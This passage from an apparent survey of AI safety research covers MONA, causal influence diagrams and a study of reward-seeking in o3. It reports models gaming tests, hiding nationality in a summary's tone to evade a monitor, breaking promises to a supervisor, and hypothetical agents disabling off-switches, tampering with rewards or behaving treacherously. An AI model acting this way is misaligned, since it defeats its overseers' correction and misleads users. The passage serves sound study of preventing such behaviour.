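In January 2025 another DeepMind team, with Shah as senior author, returned to myopia and approval. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to prevent *multi-step* reward hacks, in which an early action sets up a later payoff. A supervisor rates how useful each action seems for the future, without seeing how it turns out, and training does not pass later rewards back to earlier steps. The agent then has no incentive to set up a hack unless the preparatory step itself looks good to the supervisor.

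The team tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in two settings, giving MONA and ordinary RL the same rewards. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thoroughly they checked the code. Ordinary RL taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

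In the other setting, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, which in this invented data always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary RL, the model scored almost perfectly without alerting the monitor. It described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. The MONA model scored about 70% and did not use nationality.

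It is unclear whether the monitor caused the hidden code. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone. They suspected that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. An agent with a long planning horizon blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole for a double reward, while a fully myopic agent does not. In the main version, the approval came from the value function of a policy that already behaved as intended. As in the REALab experiment, the approval was therefore based on a right answer known in advance, although MONA also worked with a good deal of added noise if the horizon was somewhat longer.

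Farquhar and colleagues described decoupled approval as similar to MONA because both guide an agent's influence on the future with signals other than its own later rewards. They said decoupled approval makes stronger assumptions and has a more conceptual implementation. Both methods draw on Paul Christiano's earlier proposal for approval-directed agents. Unlike decoupled approval, MONA does not separate the query from the action, and its agent can still gain by making its current action look better than it is, for instance by misleading a human rater. Decoupling might not prevent this either, since such persuasion favours one particular query.

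The team also tried calculating approval in a way they considered conceptually related to decoupled approval. A frozen model finished each loan application, and the result of its decision became the approval for the summary. The agent began hacking again by slanting its summaries so that the frozen model's decisions would depend on nationality, even though the summaries did not state it. Approval must therefore depend on how good a plan looks in advance, which again relies on human foresight. As a result, MONA would probably never find a move as surprising as AlphaGo's move 37.

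On the forum, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah faced the objection that a computer-using agent would learn to impress its judges without getting anything done. Shah expected it to click some wrong links but still be useful, and he suggested letting the supervisor see the immediate result of each click. Asked why companies were not already using the method, he said part of the reason was that there was not yet much serious reward hacking. A few months later, METR reported that frontier models had exploited its scoring code.

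Heath (2026), an independent researcher, examined the Camera Dropbox results in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* and gives hacking rates of 91.5% for ordinary RL and 0.0% for MONA with a neural network. The figures come from data DeepMind had released, so they confirm what the team reported but are not a new replication. Heath's own experiments replaced the perfect supervisor with one that had learned from examples. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The best agent had trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original work.

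### Models that favour the grader

Decoupled approval and MONA change what an agent can gain by influencing its feedback. A language model may also learn to work out what its grader will reward and aim for that. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a model looks the same as one that aims to do the task itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell the two apart.

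They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader preferred one coding style and that users or developers preferred another, and trained the other on documents stating the reverse. The preferences had to conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents instead gave users and developers opposing preferences and didn't mention the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training.

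The same method worked for honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish the job only by breaking that promise. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When it read that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks, it broke its promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

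The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The documents may also have changed the models in other ways. But when Højmark and colleagues applied the method to a different model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

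They warn that a model of this kind might eventually try to seize the reward process, which would be tampering as the 2020 papers define it. Their experiments did not test for this. Decoupled approval would not necessarily prevent a model from learning to aim at pleasing its grader, because it protects the supervisor's judgement from corruption but still trains the agent to score well on that judgement.

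## Causal incentives: reading an agent's aims from a diagram

Kumar and colleagues trained an agent in REALab and found, by watching it, that it would carry off the blocks. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) sought a way to identify such incentives earlier, from a diagram of the agent's situation. A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of causes and effects with special nodes for the agent's decisions and for its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people choose well, and Everitt and colleagues used them to predict what a machine will do once training has made it good at its objective.

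### Four questions about a variable

Suppose a robot can either water a plant or wait. Its diagram has four nodes: the soil now, the action, the soil afterwards and the reward. The soil now and the action each have an arrow to the soil afterwards, which has an arrow to the reward. Another arrow, from the soil now to the action, means that the robot can see the soil before it acts. The diagram contains no numbers. A full model adds probabilities for chance events and a rule for how each variable except the action depends on its causes. The agent's policy supplies the rule for the action.

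Everitt and colleagues defined four concepts for a variable X in a diagram with one decision. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility.

| Concept | What it means | Test on the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent can do better if it observes X before deciding | Draw an arrow from X to the decision. X must still carry information about a utility that the decision affects, given the decision and the agent's other observations |
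| Response incentive | Every optimal policy changes its decision after some change in X | Delete the arrows from useless observations. A directed path must still lead from X to the decision |
| Value of control | The agent could do better if it could also set X directly | After the same deletions, a directed path must lead from X to a utility |
| Instrumental control incentive | Influencing X is a means by which the agent gains utility | A directed path must lead from the decision through X to a utility |

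The robot does better if it sees how wet the soil is before acting, acts differently on wet and dry soil, and would gain if it could choose the starting moisture. The starting moisture can therefore have value of information, a response incentive and value of control, but not an instrumental control incentive, because no action can change it. The moisture afterwards can have value of control and an instrumental control incentive, but not the other two properties, because the robot cannot observe it or respond to it before acting.

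The test for value of information depends on a standard rule about which paths carry information. Normally a path stops carrying information once someone knows a variable along it. But where two arrows on the path point into the same variable, the path carries information only once someone knows that variable. For example, knowing that it rained doesn't help us work out whether a sprinkler was on until we see that the lawn is wet. An observation is useless in the table's sense if no path carries information between it and a utility that the decision affects.

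Everitt and colleagues proved that all four tests are *sound* and *complete*. Soundness means that if a diagram fails the test, no model with that diagram has the incentive, whatever numbers someone fills in. Completeness means that if the diagram passes, at least one such model has the incentive, though others may not. No test that uses only the diagram can therefore rule out the incentive in more cases.

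The concept of value of information dates from 1966, and value of control from 1986. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) renamed them "observation incentives" and "intervention incentives". In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out that these concepts include things an agent cannot bring about. A chess program would gain if its opponent resigned immediately, even if no move could cause that. A pilot would gain from knowing the altitude even if the sensors were broken beyond repair. The two newer concepts also take into account what the agent can influence or respond to.

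Response incentives can be good or bad. Designers want an agent to respond to its off-switch, but a university may not want its grade predictor to respond to an applicant's race. In an invented example, the predictor is given each applicant's gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and that affects their university grade. Gender affects none of these, so an optimal predictor doesn't need it, and the test deletes the arrow from gender. The arrow from high school stays, which leaves a path from race to the predicted grade.

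In a model with this incentive, every optimal predictor would predict a different grade for some applicants if their race had been different. Everitt and colleagues suggested withholding the applicant's high school from the predictor. This removes the incentive, but the predictor also loses real information about education.

### A recommender that changes opinions

Their main safety example is a program that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which in turn affect later clicks, and this path passes the test for an instrumental control incentive. For instance, the program might get more clicks by making the user more emotional, if that makes it easier to predict what they will click on.

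Some illustrative numbers make the definition concrete. Suppose the program chooses between a calm post and a polarising one, and the chance of a click is

0.3 + 0.2 (if opinions become polarised) − 0.1 (if the post is polarising)

The calm post doesn't change opinions and scores 0.3. The polarising post puts some people off but also polarises their opinions, so it scores higher, at 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.4.

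To check for the incentive, keep the polarising post but hold opinions where the calm post would have left them. The score falls to 0.2. The program therefore gains 0.2 through its effect on opinions, and without that effect it would have chosen the calm post. In the formal definition, an instrumental control incentive exists if, for every optimal policy π\*,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

in some situation the agent can observe. Here E[U] is the expected utility under π\*. E[U(X_d)] is the expected utility if X alone took the value it would have had under another decision d. In the example, these are 0.4 and 0.2.

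Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the program for *predicted* clicks instead, using a separate model of the user's original opinions. The polarising post then scores 0.2 and the calm post 0.3, so the program chooses the calm post. Posts still affect opinions, but no path leads from the influenced opinions to the reward. The program still gets more reward for finding posts that the user would like.

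The prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts on the user. Carey and colleagues suggested training the model on data from users who had each seen only one post, which would leave much less data to learn from. They also warned that removing an incentive has little practical effect if another variable can act as a proxy for the one designers want to protect.

### Influence without an incentive

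In early 2021, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman objected on the forum that this redesign may not protect the user, because an agent with no incentive to change the user's opinions can still change them as a side effect.

Suppose the model predicts that a user with their original opinions would click on the polarising post with probability 0.35 instead of 0.2. That post now scores higher than the calm one, so the program shows it and the user's opinions become polarised as before. The program gains nothing from this change in opinions, and the diagram correctly shows no instrumental control incentive.

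The 0.35 could be accurate, if users simply like the post, or it could be a mistake that can't be detected from the data. If everyone who sees the polarising post becomes polarised, the data contain only click rates of 0.4 and 0.3. They include no one who saw the post and kept their old opinions, so the model's estimate of how many of the extra clicks come from the post itself can only be a guess.

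Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game whose program matches a new player with a stronger opponent who uses an expensive mace. The loser overrates the mace and buys one. The designers have the program predict purchases as if the player's ranking of weapons had not changed. But the match also teaches the player how to fight with a mace. The two changes always occur together in the data, so the program can attribute the sale to the new skill and keep arranging the same matches.

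The researchers accepted that an agent may still influence a variable that has no control incentive. They replied that the concept captures the agent's instrumental goals, and that they had renamed it from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was worse than a side effect, because the agent could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The new name does not solve that problem. That June, *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, explained that the name distinguishes control as an instrumental goal from control that arises as a side effect or through shared information. Everitt, Carey and colleagues listed the issues Armstrong and Gorman had raised among the limitations they were still analysing.

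Carey's Oxford thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), introduced a later concept that also covers side effects. An *impact incentive* on X exists if every optimal policy can move X more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. The diagram allows one whenever X and a utility are both downstream of the decision, even if no path connects X to the utility. If the baseline is showing the calm post, the recommender with the 0.35 prediction has an impact incentive on opinions. Carey, Everitt and three colleagues wrote the chapter containing this definition as an extended version of the 2021 paper.

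Designers can respond by penalising impact. With a penalty of 0.1 for shifting opinions, the polarising post drops from 0.35 to 0.25 and is no longer the best choice. But Carey notes that the penalty gives the agent a new instrumental control incentive, since it now gains by keeping opinions close to the baseline. It might suppress other people's political material if it would change users' opinions. That is useful if the designers want opinions to stay the same, but not if they want users to be free to discover new interests.

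### Interruption and reward tampering

The June 2021 progress post also described work in which Eric Langlois and Everitt used these concepts to study how RL algorithms respond when a person overrides or stops their actions. They added a variable for how people modify actions and treated the agent's whole policy as its decision, because the agent no longer fully controls each action.

A hypothetical example shows why the algorithm matters. A robot gets a reward of 1 for finishing a job, but a person on the direct route stops it half the time. The robot can first take a detour to disable its off-switch, but this lowers the reward to 0.9.

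*Black-box optimisation*, such as an evolutionary algorithm, tries whole policies and keeps those that score well. The direct route averages 0.5 and disabling the switch scores 0.9, so it disables the switch. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the next action will be the best one available and nobody will interfere. It therefore values the direct route at 1 and leaves the switch alone.

A third algorithm, SARSA, learns from the next action instead of assuming the agent will take the best one. It ignores the interruption, as Q-learning does, if it uses the action the agent chose. If it uses the action that was actually carried out, it takes later interruptions into account and disables the switch.

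Black-box optimisation can also favour policies that hide what the agent will do, if the overseer examines the agent's plans to decide whether to interrupt it. Langlois and Everitt confirmed the predicted differences in AI Safety Gridworlds and in a new environment where an agent had to behave well in a simulation before being deployed. In the new environment, black-box optimisers showed behaviour resembling a "treacherous turn", in which an agent cooperates until it is in a position to do otherwise. Q-learning is safer in these tests because its predictions about the world are wrong, so it may become less safe if designers later improve them.

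The post's other main application was reward tampering. In that work the group distinguished three targets: the program that computes the reward, the users who train a reward model, and the inputs that give the reward function information about what is happening. If an agent's action can change its future reward function, and that function determines its future reward, the diagram has a path that allows an instrumental control incentive.

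*Current-reward-function optimisation* removes this path by making the agent evaluate the future with the reward function it has now. Suppose a robot could rewrite its reward function to give 10 per step for standing still. An ordinary agent may count those future rewards as gains. An agent with the modified objective uses its current function, which gives nothing for standing still, so it has no reason to make the change.

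This creates other difficulties. If someone changes the reward function tomorrow, the robot will stop following the plan it made today. It also has no reason to seek a better reward function, because a correction would not raise its score under the current one. An alternative is to treat the true reward function as a hidden fact that the agent's actions cannot alter, and to treat feedback only as evidence about it. The agent then has a reason to learn, but must infer something it cannot observe.

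Researchers had developed several such solutions without causal diagrams. Drawing these solutions as causal diagrams showed that they all avoid the bad incentive by cutting causal links. The diagrams do not answer Shah's question of where good information about tampering would come from.

The group had also begun to extend the diagrams to several agents. In one example, a store chooses between full and half price, and a customer threatens to buy only at a discount. The threat is empty if the customer wants the product enough. The diagram lets researchers analyse the customer's choice separately and rule the threat out, which the usual game tree does not allow. When a forum reader asked whether this kind of solution always exists, the researchers replied that it does if an agent can coordinate its decisions using a shared random bit, but not always otherwise.

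### What a diagram leaves out

All this depends on having the right diagram. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues in the Causal Incentives Working Group reported that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model. Carey thought the tests were most useful when experts know what causes what but not how strongly. Experts who know less cannot draw the diagram, and those with abundant experimental data may be able to measure an unwanted effect directly. Designers often know part of the diagram because they chose the agent's objective and what it can observe.

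Two people can also draw the same system differently and find different incentives, even though the physical system and any harm it causes are the same. Carey credits Paul Christiano with an example in which a Q-learning agent influences a future state and earns reward from it. The state can have an instrumental control incentive if the whole learner counts as the agent, but the effect on the state is a side effect if the agent is only the part that picks the action with the highest estimated value.

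The tests do not measure how strong an incentive is. The recommender has the same diagram whether polarised opinions raise the click rate by 0.2 or by 0.0002. Estimating the strength from data is hard because the definition refers to a combination that never happens, such as a user who has seen the polarising post but holds the opinions they would have had after seeing the calm one. Researchers can estimate it only with further assumptions about how opinions change.

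Carey judged that the diagrams had organised safety problems that people had previously treated separately. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), for example, applies instrumental control incentives to "delicate" parts of the environment, such as users' preferences. The proposed remedy is to make the agent ignore its effects along certain paths, as in the redesigned recommender. This reduced the rate of preference change in a toy model, but the remedy still requires the delicate variable to withstand unintended influence.

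The thesis also used the diagrams to define safe shutdown. In its running example, a chatbot whose goal is long conversations could talk its user out of ending one, or open a new window after the user asks it to stop. Carey proved that such a system will not harm its overseer if it is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. These conditions depend on exactly how one variable responds to another, which a graph alone cannot show. He advised future researchers to start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help.

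He thought the concepts had been only partly successful in practice. Few researchers had tried them in experiments, and most leading AI systems did not use explicit causal models. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Everitt gives some reason for hope, since it implies that an agent able to cope with enough different changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. Carey replied that real systems are not that general, and that their knowledge may be spread over millions of weights, where designers cannot easily read it.

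Later researchers have put the diagrams to new uses. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language model draw a diagram of its own task, consult it before acting and revise it as it learns more. This saves humans from drawing every graph, but the safety analysis then depends on the model's understanding of its situation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the 2021 analysis descriptive because it starts from a given graph. The 2026 paper instead installs an incentive mechanism in a running agent and measures whether behaviour changes.

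The definitions also apply to optimal policies, which training may not produce. Carey gives the example of a lock with two dials and the combination 9-9. An agent gains from setting the second dial correctly only if it has set the first to 9, so a poorly trained agent that sets the first to 8 can lack an incentive that an optimal agent has. Conversely, if no path leads through a variable to the utility, influencing that variable cannot increase the utility under any policy, but a trained agent may still do so out of a habit that helped in an earlier environment.
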